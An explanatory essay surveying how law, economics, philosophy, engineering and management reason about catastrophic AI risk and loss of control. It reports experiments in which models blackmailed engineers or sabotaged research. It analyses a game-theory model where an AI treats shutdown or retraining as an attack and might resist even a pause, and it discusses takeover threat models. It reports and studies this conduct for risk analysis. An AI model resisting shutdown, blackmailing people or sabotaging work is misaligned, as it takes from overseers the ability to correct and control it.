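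Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong problem, because human agents tend to cause harm through disloyalty and AI agents through incompetence. This describes a customer service program that gives wrong information about a company's policies, but it fits less well with experiments in which models blackmailed engineers or secretly sabotaged research, since those models understood the task well enough.

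Developers have one advantage over employers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that developers set an AI system's goals, while human agents come with their own desires. This advantage is limited because developers cannot yet reliably check which goals their training has produced.

Even an agent perfectly loyal to its user could harm others. Kolt's example is an agent that runs an online shop and charges some customers unfairly high prices. Kolt therefore wants designers and regulators to consider everyone an agent affects, as well as its user. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) criticises this line of research for relying on the common law tradition of England and the United States and leaving out civil, religious and customary law.

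### Legal rights as a safety measure

Agency law assumes that an AI agent works for someone. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein consider systems that pursue their own goals, and propose letting them own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. Their argument does not require AI to be conscious, and they point out that corporations already have these rights.

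In one game-theory model, the two players are humanity and a misaligned AI system of roughly human ability. Each can attack the other or leave it alone. A human attack includes switching the system off or retraining it, since either would stop it from pursuing its goals. An AI attack would permanently disempower people. The payoffs are illustrative numbers, and only their order matters.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
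|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does. It brings 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of nothing against a hostile one. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each in peace. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein think current law helps create it by treating an AI system as property that its owner may delete.

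Courts can enforce small contracts, for example one in which an AI system designs a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. A contract in which both sides promise not to attack would not help, because a successful attacker would leave no court able to enforce it.

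Whether peace is better than attacking depends on how much the players value the future. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But if each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3,000, so attacking is still better. With their numbers, peace is better only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade. Even then, each side has to trust the other, because neither wants to be the only one that stays peaceful. Granting AIs rights could help by signalling that people intend to trade.

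Trade seems to reduce conflict between people. In one randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This result is weaker evidence about AI systems, because they can copy themselves and may improve quickly. Salib and Goldstein would therefore not give them rights to reproduce, improve themselves or keep their activities private.

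The main objection is that trade protects people only while an AI system needs them or could be harmed by them. Salib and Goldstein reply that people could remain useful even to a system that was better at everything. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour gains by paying an accountant $300 to do her taxes, even if she could do them herself in half an hour, because she can earn $500 in that time. An AI system might likewise pay people to maintain its data centres while it does more valuable work.

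*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) examines when a bargain between people and an AI system would leave people better off. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, which for people could be less than they had before AI. In Mohseni's model, if AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, people need a quarter of all resources to be as well off as before. If people cannot threaten the system and it does not care about them, it will agree to this only if losing their help would reduce its output by more than a quarter. A system that could keep 90% of its output without people would give them at most a tenth of the resources.

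Salib and Goldstein accept much of this. They exclude systems that could reliably overpower humanity from their argument, and they concede that rights would do little good once people had nothing useful to offer. The objection therefore mainly limits how long rights could help. It could also matter earlier, because a side that expects to lose its bargaining power has a reason to attack while it still can. Mohseni notes the counterargument that an AI system that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them.

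In an online discussion of Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that much depends on whether people keep an advantage in producing some goods. In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (AXRP, 2026), Assadi defends a similar proposal but says Salib and Goldstein's version assumes AI systems will still want to employ people.

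Others, including Bengio and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, worry that giving AI systems rights would make it harder to require an off-switch. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply that the law already allows governments to restrict people's freedom for public safety, for example through quarantine or pre-trial detention. They argue that a pause that preserves the system's weights and state is more like these measures than like an execution. The problem barely arises for corporate rights like those Salib and Goldstein propose, since a state can dissolve a corporation.

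This is a good answer to the legal worry, but the strategic one remains. In Salib and Goldstein's game, a shutdown is an attack, and a system might resist even a temporary pause if it doubted that anyone would switch it back on.

### Accidents without a broken part

Engineers who study accidents would treat the off-switch as one part of a larger system. In a 2012 book, the engineer Nancy Leveson set out STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, such as an operator or a manager, gives commands and receives feedback. An accident can happen when the commands fail to keep the system within safe limits, even if every part works as designed.

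STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the matching method for finding dangers in advance. It has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who controls what, and what feedback they receive.
3. Ask how each command could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command.

A controller can act unsafely by failing to give a command, giving it needlessly, giving it at the wrong time or maintaining it for the wrong length of time. For an off-switch, this could mean never pressing it, shutting down a system that a hospital depends on, pressing it too late or restarting the system too soon.

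Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) applied the method to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They studied a simple arrangement in which people control a process that contains an AI system, and listed ways to lose control of it. In one, the system has goals its designers did not intend and obeys only commands that do not interfere with those goals. STPA treats this partly as a fault in the controllers' understanding, because they wrongly assumed that the system shared their goals. In another, a company lacks adequate safety limits because regulators have not kept up with AI. The list includes both disobedient systems and weak institutions, which safety and ethics researchers often study separately.

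Many older methods assume that a system's parts behave predictably and do not learn. STPA fits better because it already allows for people, who learn and sometimes deceive. Barrett and colleagues compare controlling a very capable AI to a chief executive controlling an organisation of thousands, which is collectively far more capable than any one person. They add that the comparison may not hold, because AI systems could work much faster than people and deceive on a much larger scale.

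They do not claim that the method solves alignment, and they leave open whether it would work for AGI. They suggest that if no control structure would be effective, designers could at least learn from the analysis that they should not build the system. Barrett and colleagues use STPA to study one route to existential risk, an idea that Kroll and colleagues reject, so people who share an approach to accidents can evidently still disagree about the danger.

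### Mathematicians arrive

In summer 2026 the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject, and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. He left because he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed and feared that AI could kill everyone (Gowers, 2026, *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*). In September he announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI).

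Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, joined its scientific advisory panel because he did not know how worried he should be and wanted more people to think about the question. According to Gowers, Tsimerman expects that a treaty slowing AI development would do far more for safety than a better theory, especially in the short term. But if mathematicians lowered the probability of extinction by even 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives on average.

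Mathematicians have an unusually strict standard of proof. A theorem holds in every case that satisfies its assumptions, so a proof could give a kind of assurance that tests cannot. But a theorem needs exact definitions, and researchers have not agreed on what it means for an AI system to be safe or under control. An early step is a paper by Tsimerman and the computer scientist Andrew Critch that classifies the ways AI might kill everyone and gives an example of each.

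A proof also cannot show that its assumptions hold in the real world. Mohseni proves that, in the model, people without leverage can stay as well off as before only if the AI is aligned with them. Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that people will lose their leverage as AI improves. Someone who expects that AI will always need people can therefore accept every theorem and still reject the paper's conclusion.

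Newcomers also have to learn what others have already argued. In January 2025 Gowers recorded a conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares. Gowers's main argument was that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill us. He now says that his objections then were mostly the ones that occur to people first, to which the field already had replies.

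### One text for many disciplines

Experts from different disciplines can also share ideas by agreeing on a text, such as the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs. Barrett and colleagues quote the 2025 edition's definition of loss of control, which covers AI systems that come to operate outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control".

This definition does not mention the system's goals or the cause of the loss, so it can cover both a system that actively undermines its supervisors and a society that gradually stops supervising its machines. Someone who fears a hostile AI and someone who fears careless institutions can both use it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets a lower threshold. It refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and does not say that the loss must be hard to reverse.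 An incident could therefore count as a loss of control under the code but not under the report's definition.

The 2026 edition labels loss of control a "malfunction", a term that fits a defective product better than a system that is dangerous because it does exactly what its training rewarded. The report also notes that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. A shared definition helps them see that they are discussing the same event, but it does not give an economist such as Jones the probability needed to recommend a safety budget.

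### What successful transfers have in common

The most useful transfers keep the original question but reconsider the answer. Contract theorists ask what fills the gaps in an agreement, which is a good question about AI too, although lawsuits and shame, which work on people, are poor answers for AI. Copying the answer can make matters worse, for example by giving an AI system a desire for money so that a bonus will motivate it.

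Knowing both fields also helps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote across computer science, law and economics, Salib and Goldstein wrote across law and philosophy, and Kolt has posts in both law and computer science. They also read one another's work. Kolt calls Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's research the most important earlier contribution and thanks Hadfield and Salib for comments, and Salib and Goldstein cite Kolt. So these examples come partly from one small circle. The examples also exclude unpublished attempts, so they cannot show how often such transfers fail. Nor do they show whether AI developers have changed anything because of these transfers.

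## Which assumptions drive the conclusions?

Disagreements about catastrophic AI risk are mostly about how AI systems will behave and whether anyone could undo a failure. Scholars with the same training often disagree about both. Studies that examine the arguments premise by premise show this, as does the way each discipline's advice changes when a single assumption changes. Training still matters, partly because each discipline has its own habits about who must prove what.

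### What 81 papers leave out

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for unstated assumptions in peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases of academic journals, for phrases such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". The search returned 233 results. They removed 45 duplicates and then the papers that did not focus on the subject, which left 81. At least two of the three researchers read each paper.

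Many of the papers describe AI in human terms, as a rival that beats people at chess, Go or exams. Many also link the loss of control to consciousness or sentience. One paper places the turning point when machines become self-conscious, and another predicts that AI will develop motives as it becomes aware of its own mortality. Bareis and colleagues object that such authors usually assume, without explaining how, that machines will reach these states.

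They also found that estimates of probabilities and dates were very common. One author, for example, gave AGI a 5% chance of arriving within a few years. Bareis and colleagues argue that such figures make guesses look precise and give their authors the authority of experts. A forecaster could reply that a warning without a number is no better founded and is harder to check.

Bareis and colleagues' most striking finding is that almost none of the 81 papers discuss the chips, money, regulation or politics that AI development depends on. Thorstad's paper on the limits to rapid growth is an exception. They suspect the others omit these topics because computer scientists and engineers wrote most of the papers. However, Bareis and colleagues rarely give counts, so readers cannot tell how many papers "many" or "almost none" means.

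The three researchers draw on technology assessment, a field that studies how new technologies may affect society, often to advise policymakers. They set out to find what authors ignore, and they judge a forecast by how firmly it rests on present social and material conditions. An unprecedented event will nearly always look implausible by that standard, so the method favours their conclusion that these scenarios are "wishful worries" that policymakers need not prioritise. A safety researcher could accept everything they found in the 81 papers and reply that weak arguments for a danger don't show that the danger is absent.

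The choice of papers also affects the review's conclusions. The review left out preprints, books and forum posts, where much AI safety research appears. This excluded Carlsmith's report, which devotes a whole premise to the incentives for building dangerous systems. The criticism about consciousness does not apply to some of the more careful arguments. Growiec and Prettner state in *The Economics of p(doom)* that an AI takeover requires neither consciousness nor hostility, only a conflict between the system's goals and ours. The search ended before the 2025 blackmail experiments and the 2026 hacking incidents, so the papers could not cite them.

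### Where podcast guests part ways

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), who work at business schools, studied spoken arguments instead in *Why They Disagree*. They covered nearly all of the first 493 episodes, up to March 2026, of Lex Fridman's podcast, which features long interviews with researchers and executives. They used language models to summarise what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, and then to extract 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind them.

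The models then compared every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, looking for claims that could not both be true. They also separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if another disagreement were settled. The examples in the table come from LeCun and Yampolskiy. The figures for definitions were calculated by subtraction.

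| Type of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | A personal AI assistant would block manipulation by other AI systems | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past fact | New technologies have always led to countermeasures | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | Human extinction is unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |
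| Definition | Controlling superintelligence forever is like building a perpetual motion machine | about 5.5% | about 4% |

Causal claims and forecasts make up two-fifths of the premises but two-thirds of the root disagreements. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, agree that extinction is unacceptable but disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safeguards to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. LeCun expects a large number of good AI systems to contain the bad ones, while Yampolskiy thinks there would be no second chance.

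Koçak and colleagues trace the wider dispute to whether people see AI as designed or emergent. Some optimists see it as an artefact whose makers can anticipate and control what it does, and which lacks the drives that evolution gave animals. Pessimists see a process whose abilities and failures its makers cannot fully foresee. Perrow raised a similar question about whether designers can foresee failures in nuclear plants. The pessimists' most common argument was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for people.

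The guests also mostly disagreed about the same thing when they discussed existential risk. Their opposing conclusions directly contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs, compared with 37% for AI's effects on jobs and 26% for its effects on human relationships.

The finding that few disagreements were about values calls for more caution. Nearly everyone thinks extinction is bad, so a conversation about whether it will happen may never reveal how much economic growth each speaker would give up to avoid it. Speakers left 42.5% of the value premises unstated, so the language models had to infer them. Koçak and colleagues point out that the 2023 adversarial collaboration, described in Rosenberg and Karger's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), gave unstated values more chance to surface but still traced the disagreement mainly to forecasts and causal beliefs.

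Two doctoral students checked 200 arguments that the models had extracted and accepted 196 without reservation. In an earlier version, they had found fault with 11 of 109. Both checks used the same 30 summaries, so the improvement may not fully carry over to new material. The students did not check how the models compared the arguments. Fridman's guests are not a representative sample of any discipline, and the published results do not sort them by field. The study therefore shows which kinds of premise divide people, but not whether academic training leads people to accept those premises.

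### Three disciplines, two opposite conclusions

Two works that draw on the same three disciplines suggest that narrow training isn't the main cause of the disagreement. If it were, people who read widely should agree more. *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article by Milton Mueller in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, calls AGI an "illusion" that distracts from the governance of digital technology. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI write this paper* (2024) introduced an earlier version. In it, Mueller reviewed work from computer science, economics and philosophy and identified three fallacies: that a machine could have general intelligence like a person's, that it would have human-like goals and a wish to preserve itself, and that superior calculation would make it powerful.

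Growiec and Prettner review the same disciplines and reach almost the opposite conclusion. They accept Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis and add an economic reason to expect a takeover: competition pushes companies to hand decisions to faster and cheaper machines.

Mueller's earlier version was written before the blackmail experiments, which make it harder to dismiss self-preserving behaviour in machines as imaginary. But Kutasov and colleagues think the models were imitating patterns in human writing, an explanation closer to Mueller's view than to Bostrom's.

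The effect of one assumption is easy to see in Growiec and Prettner's formula for the probability of doom:

*p*(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

Here *p*₁ is the probability that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, *p*₂ that it takes over the main decisions, and *p*₃ that its goals are then misaligned. The last term covers a system that starts with good goals but cannot be corrected when they go wrong, which has probability *p*₄. Someone who gives every step 50% gets 19%. If they lower only *p*₂, to 1%, because they think AI is a tool that people will keep control of, the result falls to 0.4%.

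People can also reach the same total from very different beliefs. Someone who is certain that such AI will arrive, but gives takeover and misalignment 30% each and failure of correction 50%, gets about 20%. In a survey, this person would appear to agree with the one who gave every step 50%, but the two might want to fund different safeguards.

### One release decision, five verdicts

Suppose an AI company wants to release a powerful new system. Some experts estimate a 1% chance that the release leads to an irreversible loss of human control, and others call that figure baseless. The company could wait while researchers investigate. Nobody has put this case to members of the five disciplines, so the verdicts below are inferences from each discipline's methods and rules. Many people in each field would disagree with them.

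A computer scientist who works on safety would tell the company to wait. It is the company's job to show that the system is safe, and good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of safety if the system can recognise a test. METR found that even Anthropic's long risk report was not enough to rule out misalignment.

A philosopher would examine how the experts arrived at 1%. If that estimate is sound, and a loss of control would kill everyone, the expected death toll from the release is 80 million. That is a strong reason to wait even without counting future generations, and many philosophers would add that a company has no right to impose such a risk on people who never agreed to it.

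An economist would compare the risk with the benefits. Suppose that the system raises growth from 2% to 3.5% a year, the median that economists forecast for rapid AI progress, and that people's utility has a curvature of 2. Jones's model of growth and extinction then gives a largest acceptable risk of about 2%, so the company should release the system. With a curvature of 3 the limit is 0.9%, and the company should wait. With logarithmic utility the limit is nearly 10%. (All three figures are generous to the company, since they credit one system with the growth effects of AI as a whole.)

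A lawyer in California would probably classify this as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so a large developer would have to publish its assessment. But the statute gives officials no power to block the release, and victims could sue only after they were harmed. The law therefore permits the company to go ahead, though this is not a recommendation to do so.

A management scholar would advise waiting. They would want someone independent of the launch team to decide, and would treat the dispute itself as a warning. A 1% risk is also a hundred times the yearly limit that the British nuclear industry accepts for each plant.

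The company would also have to decide how much to spend on safety. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a rule from information security to the control of AI agents. Gordon and Loeb derived the rule in 2002: under broad assumptions, an organisation should never spend more on protection than about 37% of the loss it would expect without it. A company worth $500 billion can lose at most that amount, so a 1% risk of losing it all is an expected loss of $5 billion and justifies spending at most $1.85 billion. If the company instead counted other people's losses, valuing the lives of 340 million Americans at $10 million each, the expected loss would be $34 trillion and the spending limit about $12.6 trillion, or 6,800 times as high.

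### Changing one assumption at a time

The table shows what happens to the five verdicts when one assumption changes and the others stay the same. Bold marks a verdict that flips. "Release" includes release with ordinary precautions, such as limits on who may use the system.

| Assumption changed | Computer science (safety) | Philosophy | Economics | Law | Management |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wait | Wait | Release | Release | Wait |
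| The system is only a tool | **Release** | **Release** | Release | Release | **Release** |
| The other side bears the burden of proof | **Release** | Wait | Release | **Wait** | **Release** |
| Future people count for much less (philosophy) or much more (economics) | Wait | Wait | **Wait** | Release | Wait |
| People can correct errors afterwards | **Release** | **Release** | Release | Release | **Release** |
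| Only observed harm counts as evidence | Wait | **Release** | Release | Release | Wait |

**Tool or agent.** If AI is a tool, it does not try to take control, so the remaining danger comes from the people who use it. This assumption is close to the popular argument that an AI catastrophe would require human weakness. Even if that argument is right, Swoboda and colleagues consider it debatable whether society could do without much study of AI takeover.

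Treating AI as a tool also reduces the benefits one can expect from it. In Growiec and Prettner's model, explosive growth requires machines to take over high-level decisions, because human decision-makers would slow everything else down. Someone who accepts their model therefore cannot expect 30% growth from AI and also dismiss a takeover on the grounds that AI is a tool, though they could dismiss it on those grounds if they expected growth of 3.5%.

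**Burden of proof.** The legal verdict depends on who has to prove their case. If critics had to prove that the system was dangerous, they would fail, because the 1% is disputed. The engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch were in the same position. Under a licensing law, the company would have to prove that its system was safe, and it could not do so either. The philosopher's and economist's verdicts stay the same because both multiply a probability by what is at stake, which doesn't require either side to prove anything. But they still have to decide whose probability to use, and that decision can reopen the dispute about the burden of proof.

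**Future people.** Even if the philosopher ignores future generations, the 1% risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Those deaths could be outweighed if the system would save many lives. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent half of those deaths, waiting three years to remove the risk would mean 90 million preventable deaths, more than the 80 million expected from the risk. The economist's conclusion depends more on how much weight the future receives. In the example above, lowering the total discount rate from 2% to 0.2% a year cuts the largest acceptable risk from 2% to about 0.5%, so the company should wait. If AI also lengthened lives, giving more weight to the future could instead favour release.

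**Correcting errors.** If people could reverse a loss of control, all five would accept a gradual release and learn from mistakes, although a reversible loss would hardly be a catastrophe. LeCun and Yampolskiy's dispute about recovery therefore matters a great deal. *AI Safety* (2024), a philosophy paper, accepts that ordinary repairs can work. For example, an antiviral drug could counter a virus that an AI system is about to spread. But the paper argues that repairs always depend on fallible people and institutions. It also argues that as systems grow larger and more complex, the balance between the damage they can do and people's ability to repair it will fluctuate, so some damage may be too great to repair.

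In *The Wicked Nature of AGI*, a law journal article, Doker (2025) borrows the term "wicked problem" from planning theory. People cannot agree on how to define a wicked problem, and they cannot practise solving it because every attempt has lasting consequences. Kapoor and colleagues, who rely on society's resilience, would say that most problems with AI are not like this.

**Evidence.** Nobody has observed AI systems escaping human control on a catastrophic scale. If only observed harm counts, the philosopher can no longer rely on the 1% and has no reason to wait. The safety researcher and the management scholar still say wait, because the company bears the burden of proof and has no record of safe operation. A demand for hard evidence therefore favours release only if critics bear the burden of proof. Bareis and colleagues ask for evidence from people who predict a catastrophe, whereas Navaie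 asks for it from people who say a system is safe, so their similar standards lead to opposite advice.

### Does discipline or assumption do the work?

Three of the five changes flip three verdicts each, and two of those bring all the disciplines into agreement. But the result depends partly on who represents each field. A computer scientist who sees AI as normal technology would have said "release" from the start, and an economist who assumed a curvature of 3 would have said "wait". The verdicts are also derived from the assumptions, so the table cannot show how real people form their views.

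Better evidence comes from people who share a discipline but make different assumptions. In his 2024 forecast, Acemoglu treats AI as a way to do some existing tasks more cheaply. He predicts a small gain in productivity and doesn't mention extinction. Growiec and Prettner, also economists, assume that AI could pursue its own goals and take over, and they conclude that the world is spending far too little on safety. Jones also allows for extinction and favours heavy spending. Among computer scientists, Bengio expects systems that may resist control, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect people and institutions to stay in control. Field's finding that AI experts' beliefs form two clusters suggests the same division among them more generally.

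The economists' conclusions are evidence of what they believe, even where their figures are doubtful. In the March 2025 version of Jones's spending paper, the best policy against a 1% risk is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. At $85,000 of GDP per person, this would cost each American about $134,000 over the decade, but at $10 million per life, the reduction in risk is worth only about $33,000. The model seems to include the effects of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. Removing the whole risk would still be worth $100,000 to each person, so Jones's general point holds even though the recommended budget isn't justified.

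One weakness of these comparisons is that economists who write about extinction may have been worried before they built their models, and may have chosen assumptions to match. A stronger test would be to have randomly chosen economists analyse the same decision twice, once treating AI as a tool and once as an agent.

Karger and colleagues came close to such a test. Economists forecast slower growth than AI specialists did, even when both groups assumed the same scenario of rapid AI progress. Their professional training may explain the difference, unless the two groups imagined different AI systems. On present evidence, beliefs about how AI will behave explain who expects a catastrophe better than discipline does, while professional training has some influence on what people think powerful AI would do to the economy.

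### Rival explanations

People may choose a field because of their existing beliefs about AI or their willingness to take risks. In slides from a talk, Jones (2025) notes that people with logarithmic utility would accept a large extinction risk, and wonders whether entrepreneurs are "not very risk averse".

If people mostly select their fields this way, differences between groups are weak evidence of how training affects people. Researchers could measure that effect by surveying students before they specialise and again several years later, but nobody seems to have done this for AI risk.

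Financial interests may also influence the conclusions. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes how AI companies made AGI's transformative effects central to their pitch to investors, and Bareis and colleagues likewise think companies promote AGI to raise their own value. But a company could also profit by playing down the danger, since that might help it avoid regulation. Because financial interests could lead to either alarm or reassurance, they don't explain much by themselves.

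Financial interest also fails to explain why people without an obvious stake disagree. A German government ministry paid for Bareis and colleagues' review, which dismisses most existential scenarios as speculation. Poland's national science funder supported Growiec and Prettner, who want much more spending to prevent such scenarios. These are only two cases, and the Polish grant was for a project on whether AGI will bring extinction or abundance, so the funder at least considered the question worth studying. Funding probably influences which questions researchers can study more than which answers they reach.

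Alarming claims may help an academic's career in some fields and hurt it in others. Bareis and colleagues ask whether journals that depend on citation scores are vulnerable to sensational papers. Growiec, by contrast, reports that economics journals repeatedly rejected a paper about extinction without review. Both could be right about their own part of academia, but neither has shown it. Bareis and colleagues could test their suspicion by checking whether the most dramatic of their 81 papers are cited more often than the cautious ones.

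The last possibility is that sceptics do not know the arguments. Growiec and Prettner cite Field's survey to support this, but Field found only a weak correlation between familiarity and concern.

Some sceptics also know the arguments well. Thorstad has written detailed replies to them, Mueller has reviewed the literature, and so have Bareis and colleagues. Familiarity seems to matter more for newcomers, such as some of the Harvard audience, than for people who have debated the subject for weeks, like those in the adversarial collaboration.
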